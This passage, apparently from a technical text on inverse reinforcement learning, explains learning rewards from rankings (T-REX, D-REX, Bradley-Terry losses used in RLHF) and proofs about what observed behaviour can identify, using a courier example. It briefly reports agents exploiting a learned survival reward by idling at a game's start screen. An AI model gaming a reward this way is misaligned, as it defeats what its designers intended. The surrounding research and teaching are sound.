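Maximum margin planning produced the same direction when the designer guessed losses of 2 for A and 1 for C. A ranking with equal steps has the same effect because it places C one step below B and A two steps below B, but here the order comes from the data. The equal spacing is still an assumption, and it doesn't match her true gaps of 0.4 and 0.6.

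Castro and colleagues maximise the sum of the gaps instead of the smallest one, which can give a different answer. With a single demonstration in each rank, the gaps between B and C and between C and A add up to the gap between B and A, so C doesn't affect the total. If the program allows no slack, the courier's weights are (0.447, 0.894). A planner using them would still choose E over D, but it would give the same score to B and C, her best and second-best routes.

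Castro and colleagues tested their method on a 16 × 16 grid in which even rows were better than odd rows, a difference that the optimal policy didn't reveal. Given four ranks of policies, the method recovered a preference for even rows, and its policy performed at least 20% better than the one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The comparison favoured the ranking method, because the three lower ranks differed in how they used odd and even rows. Castro explains in a preamble that a conference rejected the paper in 2011, and that he posted it almost unchanged in 2019 because another researcher wanted to cite the three-action example.

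The program takes the ranks as given. When Castro and colleagues applied it to taxi drivers, they ranked the drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, which assumes that a low share reflects a good strategy for finding passengers. They suggest using slack to find errors in a ranking, for instance by removing or re-ranking the demonstrator who needs the most slack. But a correctly ranked demonstrator can also need slack if the features leave out something that matters.

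The person who ranks the demonstrations doesn't have to be the person who gave them. The courier's employer, who carries medical samples, would order the same routes C, B, A. A learner given that order would be estimating the employer's values, even though the employer has never driven a route. Rankings may therefore provide evidence about intended values that the courier's own choices can't. But three ranked routes are weak evidence. The weights that fit the employer's order span 143 degrees. Within that range, the weights that make the smaller of the two score gaps as large as possible are (−0.707, 0.707), which penalise speed, whereas the employer's actual weights are (0.28, 0.96).

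### T-REX: learning a reward from ranked recordings

Castro and colleagues' program needs someone to choose the features. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced in their paper on suboptimal demonstrations, instead trains a neural network to score states directly, including raw frames from a video game. It doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrator took. Training proceeds as follows:

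1. Pick two demonstrations of different rank and cut a partial trajectory, or snippet, from each.
2. Run every state in both snippets through the network and add up the predicted rewards. Call the totals J_low for the snippet from the lower-ranked demonstration and J_high for the other.
3. Convert the totals into a probability that the higher-ranked snippet is better: P = exp(J_high) / (exp(J_low) + exp(J_high)).
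4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss −log P, and repeat with new snippets.
5. Once the reward network has finished training, use reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high predicted return.

The formula in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a standard model of paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(J_high) shows that only the difference between the totals matters:

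P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(J_high − J_low)))

Under the courier's true weights, B scores 0.4 higher than C, so the model gives B a probability of 0.60 of winning the comparison. C beats A with probability 0.65, and B beats A with probability 0.73. The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers. For B over C it is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. The first four steps are therefore a classification problem, and the learner has to act in the environment only in step 5.

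Cutting recordings into snippets provides many more training pairs. Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. In the simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues cut 50-step snippets from 1,000-step recordings. Each recording has 951 possible starting points, so one pair of recordings yields about 900,000 pairs of snippets, though many of these overlap.

The disadvantage is that a snippet inherits the rank of its whole recording. Suppose the courier takes B four times and A once in a good week, and A three times and C twice in a bad week. If each snippet is one day, a randomly chosen day from the good week is better than one from the bad week 80% of the time. They tie 12% of the time, and in the remaining 8% the label wrongly ranks A above C. For most of the video games, Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better recording to start no earlier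 than the one from the worse recording. They found that this worked better, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. It assumes that later stages are better, which suits games but not every task.

Comparing snippets of equal length also leaves the zero point of the reward undetermined. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every state raises both totals by the same amount and leaves P unchanged. But in a game that can end early, a reward of 0.1 per step gives the agent a reason to keep playing, and a reward of −0.1 gives it a reason to finish.

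T-REX requires ranked demonstrations but doesn't specify how to rank them. In most of their experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings by their true returns, which an ordinary user doesn't have. They also tried ranking a learning agent's recordings in the order they were made, assuming that later attempts are better. Finally, they had crowd workers watch pairs of videos and pick the better performance. Even after Brown and colleagues took the most common of six answers and discarded ties, the workers' rankings matched the true order for only 63% to 88% of pairs. T-REX often outperformed its best demonstration in simulations, but ranking by true returns assumes a judge who makes no mistakes.

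### Fixed margins and logistic losses

Castro and colleagues' program and T-REX both penalise a reward that ranks demonstrations in the wrong order, but they calculate the penalty differently. A maximum-margin method typically uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the better demonstration's score minus the worse one's. This loss falls linearly until the gap reaches 1, then stays at zero. T-REX uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−gap)), which is −log P written in terms of the gap. It keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

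| Gap | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Slope of hinge loss | Slope of logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 1.31 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.12 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a comparison affects training. With the hinge loss, a comparison has full influence until the better demonstration outscores the worse one by the fixed margin, and none after that. With the logistic loss, its influence shrinks smoothly as the score gap grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining, because training concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't yet separated.

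The losses also respond differently to disagreement. Suppose 60% of judges prefer B to C, and this is the only comparison. The hinge loss is smallest when B scores 1 higher than C, and the same gap would be best if 90% preferred B. The logistic loss is smallest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for 60% and at 2.20 for 90%. Like maximum-entropy methods, the logistic loss can use the frequency of disagreement to estimate how much better one option is. This works if the judges' errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Otherwise, the estimate can stay wrong however many comparisons the judges make.

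When all the judges agree, the weights can grow without limit, as in maximum-entropy IRL with too few trips. Multiplying the courier's weights by 10 keeps the order B, C, A but raises the probability of B over C from 0.60 to 0.98, which reduces the loss.

The direction of the weights can still converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that when some linear weights satisfy every comparison, gradient descent with small enough fixed steps makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the maximum-margin answer. They explain that once the gaps are large, the losses shrink exponentially, so the comparisons with the smallest gaps dominate the updates. For the courier's ranking, the direction approaches (0.625, 0.781), the same answer as before, even though the logistic loss has no fixed margin.

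The weights approach their final direction very slowly. For almost all datasets, their distance from it after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the later part of training as mostly lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them. Soudry and colleagues caution that adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, can lead to a different direction. T-REX trains a multi-layer network with Adam, so their theorem doesn't show which of the rewards that fit the ranking T-REX will learn.

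T-REX has to control the scale of its learned reward before the reinforcement learning step. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks, divided each one's output by its standard deviation and averaged the results. They then added a hand-written penalty for using large forces at the joints, so the scale of the learned reward affects how much that penalty matters. In the video games, they passed each state's reward through a sigmoid function, which maps it to between 0 and 1. This can change which trajectory has the higher total. A trajectory with rewards of 4 and −1 has a higher total than one with rewards of 1 and 1, but after the sigmoid the totals are 1.25 and 1.46. The agent may therefore optimise a reward that no longer fits the ranking.

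Developers use the same logistic loss to train language models on human judgments. People compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry version as the canonical way to build such a model. The calculation is the same as in T-REX, except that the reward model usually gives the whole response one score instead of adding up scores for successive states.

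Some developers have put a margin back in. When annotators say how much better a response is, the margin can depend on their answer. Meta's Llama 2 language model used the loss

−log σ(gap − m), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

One version set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". These values serve the same purpose as the losses a designer chooses in maximum margin planning. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers pick the values of m by intuition, without any model of how people assign grades.

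As an alternative, Afsharrad and colleagues also use ordinal regression, but they place thresholds between levels of preference, whereas Castro and colleagues place them between the scores of neighbouring ranks. The range between two thresholds corresponds to "slightly better", for example, and training learns the thresholds and the reward together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that without a penalty on size, the solutions can again grow without limit. On held-out comparisons, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time. The method avoids choosing the margins by hand, but the thresholds reflect how annotators use the grading scale, which may differ from how much they value the responses.

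### D-REX: making a ranking by adding noise

Often nobody has ranked the demonstrations, or they are too similar to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, propose a way to manufacture a ranking, which they call Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX):

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
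2. Choose a series of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each level, run the cloned policy several times, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε at every step.
3. Rank each run by its noise level, with less noise counting as better.
4. Give the ranked runs to T-REX to learn a reward.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high predicted return.

In the video games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels from 0.02 to 1 and made 20 runs at each. In the robot tasks, they used 20 levels and made five runs at each. They discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because the order of such pairs was unreliable.

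The method assumes that the cloned policy is better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. It therefore treats features that become rarer with more noise as valuable and those that become more common as harmful. Syed and Schapire's method required prior knowledge of which features were good and which were bad, whereas D-REX is meant to infer this from the effects of noise.

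Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a simplified proof. Suppose the clone takes the best action with probability β in every state, and there are many possible actions. In a run of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

T × (1 − β(1 − ε)).

With T = 100 and β = 0.7, this is 30 mistakes without noise, 65 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. The proof is about the number of mistakes, though, and some mistakes lower the return far more than others. Brown and colleagues also measured returns in two robot tasks and seven video games, and found that they fell almost steadily as noise increased.

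D-REX can improve on the courier who takes B on four days out of five and C on the fifth. Suppose each trajectory is a single trip, and D-REX ranks trips by a perfect clone of the courier above trips by a random driver, who picks each route equally often. When one trip is along B and the other along C, the clone's trip is along B four times out of five. The clone never takes A, so a trip along A is never ranked higher. The learned reward correctly ranks the routes B, C, A, and the resulting policy takes B every day. It earns 4.2, compared with the courier's average of 4.12.

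Now suppose that out of habit she takes C on four days and B on the fifth. She earns 3.88 on average and random driving earns 3.73, so adding noise still makes the clone worse, as D-REX assumes. But the less noisy trip now uses C rather than B four times out of five, so the resulting policy takes C every day and earns 3.8, less than she does. In a single decision like this one, D-REX learns to prefer whatever the demonstrator does most often, which removes occasional errors but makes habitual ones more frequent.

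The noise therefore turns the assumption that the demonstrator is better than random into thousands of comparisons, without adding new information about what anyone values. In the video games, the learned reward was often slightly positive for merely staying alive, and some agents collected it by waiting at the start screen. Brown and colleagues therefore added information of their own: four recordings in which the player does nothing, ranked last. They acknowledge that this encodes some knowledge of the domain, and that doing nothing might be the best policy in extremely risky situations.

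### When a ranking is enough to beat the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrations on average. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. Let e be its largest error in any state, and let d be the largest difference in any single feature expectation between the truly optimal policy and the learned one. The learned policy does better if

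(optimal return) − (average return of the demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. Differences in features contribute at most d, because the weights are bounded. Errors in the reward add up to at most e/(1 − γ) in either direction over a whole trajectory, so they can change the difference between two policies by at most twice that amount. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than the total limit, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator. With γ = 0.9, e = 0.02 and d = 0.1, for example, this limit is 0.5.

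Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, provided the learner can still infer an accurate reward from them. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The courier who usually takes B loses 0.08 a day to mistakes. If we treat her single decision as a problem with γ = 0 and assume the learned policy takes B, the theorem requires an error below 0.04. The weights (0.5, 0.5) underestimate C's return by 1.3, yet the policy learned from them still takes B and outperforms her. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward. The condition applies to any method of learning a reward, with or without rankings.

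Two propositions explain why rankings should help to reduce the error. The first repeats Castro and colleagues' three-action example and adds that ranking all three actions rules out the reward under which two of them tie. The second is that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the best policy. Brown and colleagues define ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights that fit the data, counting only weights of length at most 1. Knowing the best policy means knowing that it beats every other policy. A complete ranking includes those comparisons and adds the comparisons among the other policies, which can shrink the set of possible weights but can't enlarge it.

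The second proposition compares a complete ranking with one part of that ranking. Users of T-REX or D-REX don't face this comparison, because their demonstrations may all be poor and the ranking may therefore omit the best policy. If the observer knows only that the courier prefers C to A, the possible weights span 180 degrees, nearly five times the range that remains if the observer knows that B is best.

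Brown and colleagues also estimate how many comparisons are enough. Each ranked pair of trajectories restricts the weights to one side of a boundary through zero, which they call a half-space constraint. According to their corollary, reducing the ambiguity by x% takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random constraints. For a 99% reduction, k = log₂ 100 = 6.64, so seven comparisons should be enough, whatever the number of features.

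The formula follows from the assumption that each new constraint removes half of the remaining wrong weights. Seven constraints would then leave 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. But weights close to the true ones give the same ranking on most comparisons, so few constraints eliminate them, and they make up a growing share of the weights that remain. With two features and boundaries in uniformly random directions, the share remaining after k constraints is 1/(k + 1) on average. Seven constraints leave 12.5%, and a 99% reduction takes 99 constraints.

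With many features, the assumption that each comparison halves the remaining volume of possible weights is more accurate at first, but reducing the volume does less to narrow down the direction of the true weights. For 100 features and uniformly random constraints, seven comparisons remove about 99% of the volume, yet a typical surviving set of weights still points about 87 degrees away from the true one, compared with about 90 degrees for a random guess.

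Brown and colleagues call this kind of random sampling infeasible in practice because it would require ranking random trajectories by the true reward. D-REX uses noisy runs instead, which can be much less varied. In the courier's single decision, the average features at each noise level lie on a straight line between those of the clone and those of random driving. Comparing every pair of averages from 20 noise levels therefore gives the same constraint 190 times. Individual trips vary more, but their constraints can contradict one another because a less noisy trip can be worse than a noisier one.

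## Proofs about what perfect observation can identify

Several sets of weights fit the courier's recorded choices. Recording more choices often helps, but some ambiguity would remain even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation. Theorists isolate this ambiguity by assuming unlimited data with no recording errors.

The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the data under the stated assumptions. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would narrow this set to rewards that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Someone who wants the best route through the town's current roads can tolerate more ambiguity than someone who wants to predict what the courier would do after a road closure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists which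 changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged, and which leave the result of each use unchanged. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use when every change that doesn't affect the data also doesn't affect the result.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

An observer of an optimal demonstrator can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere or determine the reward's scale. Both problems also arise in Ng and Russell's linear program. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose at random if the reward were constant, so an observer can rule that out when her choices show a preference. How consistently she chooses also reveals the reward's scale, but only if the observer knows β. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5 produce the same choices as weights of (3, 4) with β = 1. Both sets of weights rank all policies the same way, so the difference matters only if a designer adds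 the inferred reward to another term, such as a fuel cost.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the courier moves between a depot and a hospital, with γ = 0.9. She earns 9 each time she drives from the depot to the hospital with a parcel, and nothing otherwise. The depot has a potential of 0, and the table shows her rewards for two possible hospital potentials.

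| Move | True reward | Shaped reward, Φ(hospital) = −10 | Shaped reward, Φ(hospital) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to hospital | 9 | 0 | 99 |
| Hospital to depot | 0 | 10 | −100 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at hospital | 0 | 1 | −10 |

Under all three rewards, the best policy is to drive back and forth. She seems to care only about getting back to the depot when the hospital potential is −10, and to love arriving at the hospital and hate leaving it when the potential is 100. Her behaviour is the same because the potentials cancel from one step to the next. The return of an endless trajectory starting in state s changes by −Φ(s) whichever actions she takes, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

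Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping in which every state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ). If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so adding a constant is no longer potential shaping. This is why adding a constant to T-REX's learned reward could change how long an agent kept playing a game.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many of the reward's numbers remain undetermined when the demonstrator follows the causal-entropy model, which favours varied actions. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In the two-place example, the reward has four unknown numbers and the policy supplies two. Cao and colleagues prove that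 for any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy.

Skalse and colleagues identify another ambiguity when an action has an uncertain outcome and the reward depends on that outcome. Suppose the courier's reward for taking the ring road is 5 when it is clear, which is 80% of the time, and −5 when it is jammed. Her average reward is 3. She would get the same average, and so make the same choices, if she preferred jams and her reward were 1 for a clear road and 11 for a jam.

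Finally, the reward can differ in places the demonstrator never goes. Boltzmann-rational demonstrators eventually try every action, so their behaviour leaves the reward open in this way only in places they cannot reach. An optimal demonstrator may never visit most of the town. If the courier never crosses the harbour bridge, the harbour could have any reward too low to make the detour worthwhile.

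### What happens when the environment changes

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, every reward in the feasible set orders all policies correctly in the environment where the observer collected the data. The remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless in that environment, as long as the observer has the right behavioural model.

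An observer watching an optimal demonstrator can learn which policies are best but, except in very restricted cases, can't learn how the others rank. Even to learn all the best policies, the observer needs the demonstrator to take every optimal action at least sometimes. If two routes are equally good and she always takes the same one out of habit, the observer can't tell that the other is just as good.

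These guarantees can fail when the environment changes. The table shows which differences between the inferred and true rewards can lead a planner to a worse policy.

| Difference from the true reward | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
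| Reward moved between outcomes of one action | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |
| Rewards in places the demonstrator never goes | Harmless from the same starting points | Can mislead | Can mislead |
| Order of policies that are not optimal | Harmless for finding the best policy | Can mislead | Can mislead |

A planner using wrongly inferred rewards can choose the wrong road when transition probabilities change. Suppose a side street always earns 2. With jams on 20% of days, the ring road is better under both explanations of the courier's behaviour. If jams occur on half of days, the ring road's true average falls to 0, but a planner using the rewards under which she enjoys jams calculates an average of 6 and keeps choosing it. More extreme rewards lead to errors after smaller changes. A reward of 43 for a clear road and −157 for a jam also averages 3 when jams occur on 20% of days. At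 21%, this average falls to 1 and a planner using these rewards switches to the side street, although the ring road's true average is still 2.9.

Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect in the depot example. With a hospital potential of 100 and γ = 0.8, the best plan is to drive to the hospital once and stay there. Leaving immediately reduces the reward by 100, and the next delivery is now worth too little to make up for it. Under the true reward, driving back and forth is still best. Any change in γ, however small, produces this kind of error if the potential is large enough.

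*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* generalises these examples into theorems. It measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they order all policies identically, to 1, where they order them in opposite ways. If the transition probabilities change, even in a single state, the feasible set always contains rewards that differ by 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Both results hold for all three standard behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy.

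These are worst-case results, and an algorithm might still choose a reward that transfers well. Skalse and colleagues point out that their theorem about new transition probabilities depends on allowing the reward to vary with an action's outcome. The theorems allow much stranger rewards than most methods do. A planner that assumes the reward depends on a few features, with the same weights everywhere, would exclude many of the misleading rewards. Its predictions for a new environment would depend on whether that assumption was correct, which the original behaviour may not show.

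### Unlimited rankings

Rankings leave a different ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. Suppose someone compares trajectories of any length, making errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and an observer knows β. Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, the observer can identify the reward for every possible move. If the comparisons cover only complete trajectories from the usual starting points, the observer can't rule out some potential shaping.

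Surprisingly, comparisons without errors reveal less than comparisons with them. They show only the order of the routes, while the frequency of errors would also show the gaps between them. Knowing the order isn't enough to plan under uncertainty. Suppose the courier must choose between C for certain and a lottery with equal chances of B and A. Under her true weights, C earns 3.8 and the lottery averages 3.7, so she should take C. The weights (0.70, 0.71) also rank the routes B, C, A, but they give C about 3.5 and the lottery about 3.9, so the lottery would be better.

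Preferences between lotteries can fill this gap. An observer who knows all of these preferences can identify the reward up to scale, some potential shaping, and its values in places the agent can't reach.

### Watching the demonstrator in chosen environments

An observer who sees the same demonstrator in several environments can rule out rewards that fit the behaviour in only one of them. In the depot example, if a courier with γ = 0.8 kept driving back and forth, the observer could rule out the reward with a hospital potential of 100. Cao and colleagues prove that for causal-entropy demonstrators with the same reward, observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies groups of two or three such experts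 and also finds some ambiguity in the reward that expert policies can never remove.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the environments. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers constant rewards and changes of scale or zero point, and is unavoidable. Experimental unidentifiability arises when one environment doesn't distinguish between two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Their algorithm removes the second kind in two stages:

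1. Find the best and worst states. For each pair of states, build an environment in which one action stays put and the other switches to the other state. The demonstrator's choice shows which she prefers. One environment can test many separate pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.
2. Place the other states between these two. In each state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a lottery between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the demonstrator is close to indifferent.

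If the courier's three routes were states, B would be best and A worst. On a scale where A is 0 and B is 1, C is (3.8 − 3.2)/(4.2 − 3.2) = 0.6. She would prefer C to a lottery with a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of A, but would prefer the lottery if the chance of B rose to 75%. Further lotteries would narrow the range around 0.6. Once an observer knows that C lies 60% of the way from A to B, they can use the routes' features to work out that her weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.

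The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to place the others between them.

The result assumes an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state and stays the same in every experiment. The observer must also see her complete policy and be able to choose any transition probabilities. Amin and Singh acknowledge that this degree of control is unrealistic. They also give a method for choosing from a limited set of environments. It repeatedly picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards. To rule out nearly as many rewards as the best possible plan, it needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments.

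One of their examples is an agent that takes the shortest path through a maze to square x and passes square y on the way. This path doesn't reveal whether the agent values y a little or not at all. Moving the walls to change the distances can show whether it would ever go to y instead. In their simulated mazes, a single maze wasn't enough to recover the reward. The best square was worth 10, and even the most successful single-maze method had an average maximum error above 5.

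The lotteries also make the result sensitive to the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that people are often sensitive to risk, whereas the algorithm assumes that only average reward matters. If the courier disliked gambling and insisted on an 80% chance of B before giving up C, the algorithm would give C a value of 0.8 instead of 0.6. It would overestimate how much she values care relative to speed, and repeating the experiment would give the same wrong answer.

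### When the behavioural model is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person without assuming how that person chooses. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's rational and irrational habits. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

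Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy π. The courier's choice of B is therefore compatible with very different values.

| Planner | Reward | Scores for A, B and C | Courier's route | Route that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | Weights (0.6, 0.8) | 3.2, 4.2, 3.8 | B | B |
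| Take the lowest score | Weights (−0.6, −0.8) | −3.2, −4.2, −3.8 | B | A |
| Ignore the scores and take B | 0 everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | B | Any |
| Take the highest score | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | 0, 1, 0 | B | B |

An experimenter can't separate the first two explanations by choosing which roads are open or which lotteries to offer, because someone who minimises −R behaves exactly like someone who maximises R. If B closes, both take C. But a machine that tried to help the courier by maximising the negative weights would take A, her worst route.

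Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show how bad the mistake can be. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. Comparing a reward with its negative shows why. If the machine takes C, its regret is 0.4 under the courier's true reward and 0.6 under the negative. If it takes B, the regrets are 0 and 1. The two regrets always add up to the full gap between the best and worst routes, so at least one must be half the gap or more. A machine that can't rule out either reward therefore can't guarantee a regret below half the gap.

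### Why simplicity doesn't identify the true pair

Many theories can fit any set of data, and scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. An explanation in which the courier likes speed and care may seem simpler than one in which she hates both and always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Their argument has four steps:

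1. A program that describes a compatible pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that describes the policy needs only a short addition to produce a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores a reward of zero, or a maximiser rewarded for whatever it does. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
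3. Turning (p, R) into its opposite, (−p, −R), requires only a couple of minus signs. The two have nearly the same complexity.
4. A pair that matches human judgments about someone's values and mistakes contains much more information than the policy, so it is more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The first three steps are proven for programming languages that can express simple operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A realistic planner must specify many details about biases. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds after hearing an opposing argument. These disagreements support the fourth step, but also suggest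 there may be no single correct division between values and mistakes.

The first three steps are enough to show that simplicity fails to select the true pair. The stronger claim, that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, also requires the fourth. If the shortest description of the courier's behaviour were a list of her goals and biases, the true pair would be among the simplest, but so would the degenerate pairs.

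Even if two explanations have "nearly the same complexity", simplicity can still favour one of them. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so an extra ten bits for the minus signs would make the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less likely. But the extra length depends on the programming language. In a language designed for minimising costs, the true pair might be the one that needs the minus signs, and observing the courier can't show which language to use.

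Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because ignoring the reward takes no longer than following the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar complexity would rule out the standard degenerate pairs, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly. It also wouldn't rule out reversed pairs, since a reward and its negative are about equally complex.

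Asking the courier what she wants provides more evidence, but her answers are also behaviour, and a planner that ignores rewards can produce them as easily as it produces her driving. To use her answers, an observer must assume that she knows her own values and reports them accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions.

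### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a related conclusion without proving a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical difficulties of collecting data and computing an answer. He argues that it is still unsolved.

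His argument begins with the aim of making better decisions than the available human experts. With a perfectly accurate model of an expert, a machine can only copy the expert. To do better, it also needs a model of the expert's mistakes. Suppose the courier takes B on four days out of five and C on the fifth. The most accurate prediction is B with 80% probability and C with 20%. A machine will take B every day only if it treats the trips along C as mistakes, but a model that treats them as deliberate predicts her behaviour equally well. Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a machine-learning model, therefore can't show which explanation is right.

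Christiano expects a full model of human mistakes to be about as hard to write down as a full model of human behaviour. He accepts that simpler models work in narrow domains where people are close to rational. Driving from one place to another may be such a domain, but he thinks designing a city or running a company probably isn't. He also thinks progress in cognitive science will probably show that the question is poorly defined. If we ask what the human brain is optimised for, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

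Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports Christiano's claim that behaviour alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show how detailed a model of mistakes must be. Even a rough model could help in the courier's case if the only uncertainty were whether her occasional trips along C were mistakes.

### What extra assumptions add

People routinely infer what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't justify these assumptions, but someone who makes them can then infer what others want from how they behave.

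We can rule out two of these explanations with the modest assumption that the courier does better by her own values than she would by choosing at random. The reversed explanation fails because it implies that she always gets the worst result, and the one in which she has no preferences fails because she can't do better than chance. The assumption doesn't rule out a reward for doing whatever she does, because she is perfectly successful by that standard. A machine maximising that reward would copy all her mistakes. To exclude it, we could also assume that her reward depends on speed and care with the same weights on every trip. Syed and Schapire's requirement that a designer supply the sign of each weight is also a normative assumption. A designer who knows that the courier likes both speed and care can rule out the reversed reward.

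*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two broader ways to make behavioural models more realistic. Researchers can add details about human behaviour by hand or try to learn a model from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman take the first approach. Their method, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or discounting the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting can cause people to change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose the courier divides the value of a payment by 1 plus the number of days until she receives it. She can do a job that pays 10 on day 10 or one that pays 15 on day 13. On day 0, the payments are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/14 = 1.07 to her, so she plans to take the larger one. On day 10, they are worth 10 and 15/4 = 3.75, so she takes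 the smaller one.

A standard discount factor can't explain this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between the two values the same. An observer with only the standard model might conclude that she makes random errors or that her values have changed. The hyperbolic model adds a third possibility, which comes from psychology and not from her choices alone. With that model, the observer can use the data to estimate how strong the bias is. The observer still has to decide whether a helpful machine should follow the plan she made on day 0 or the choice she made on day 10. An observer whose model includes this bias may still misinterpret behaviour caused by a bias the model leaves out.

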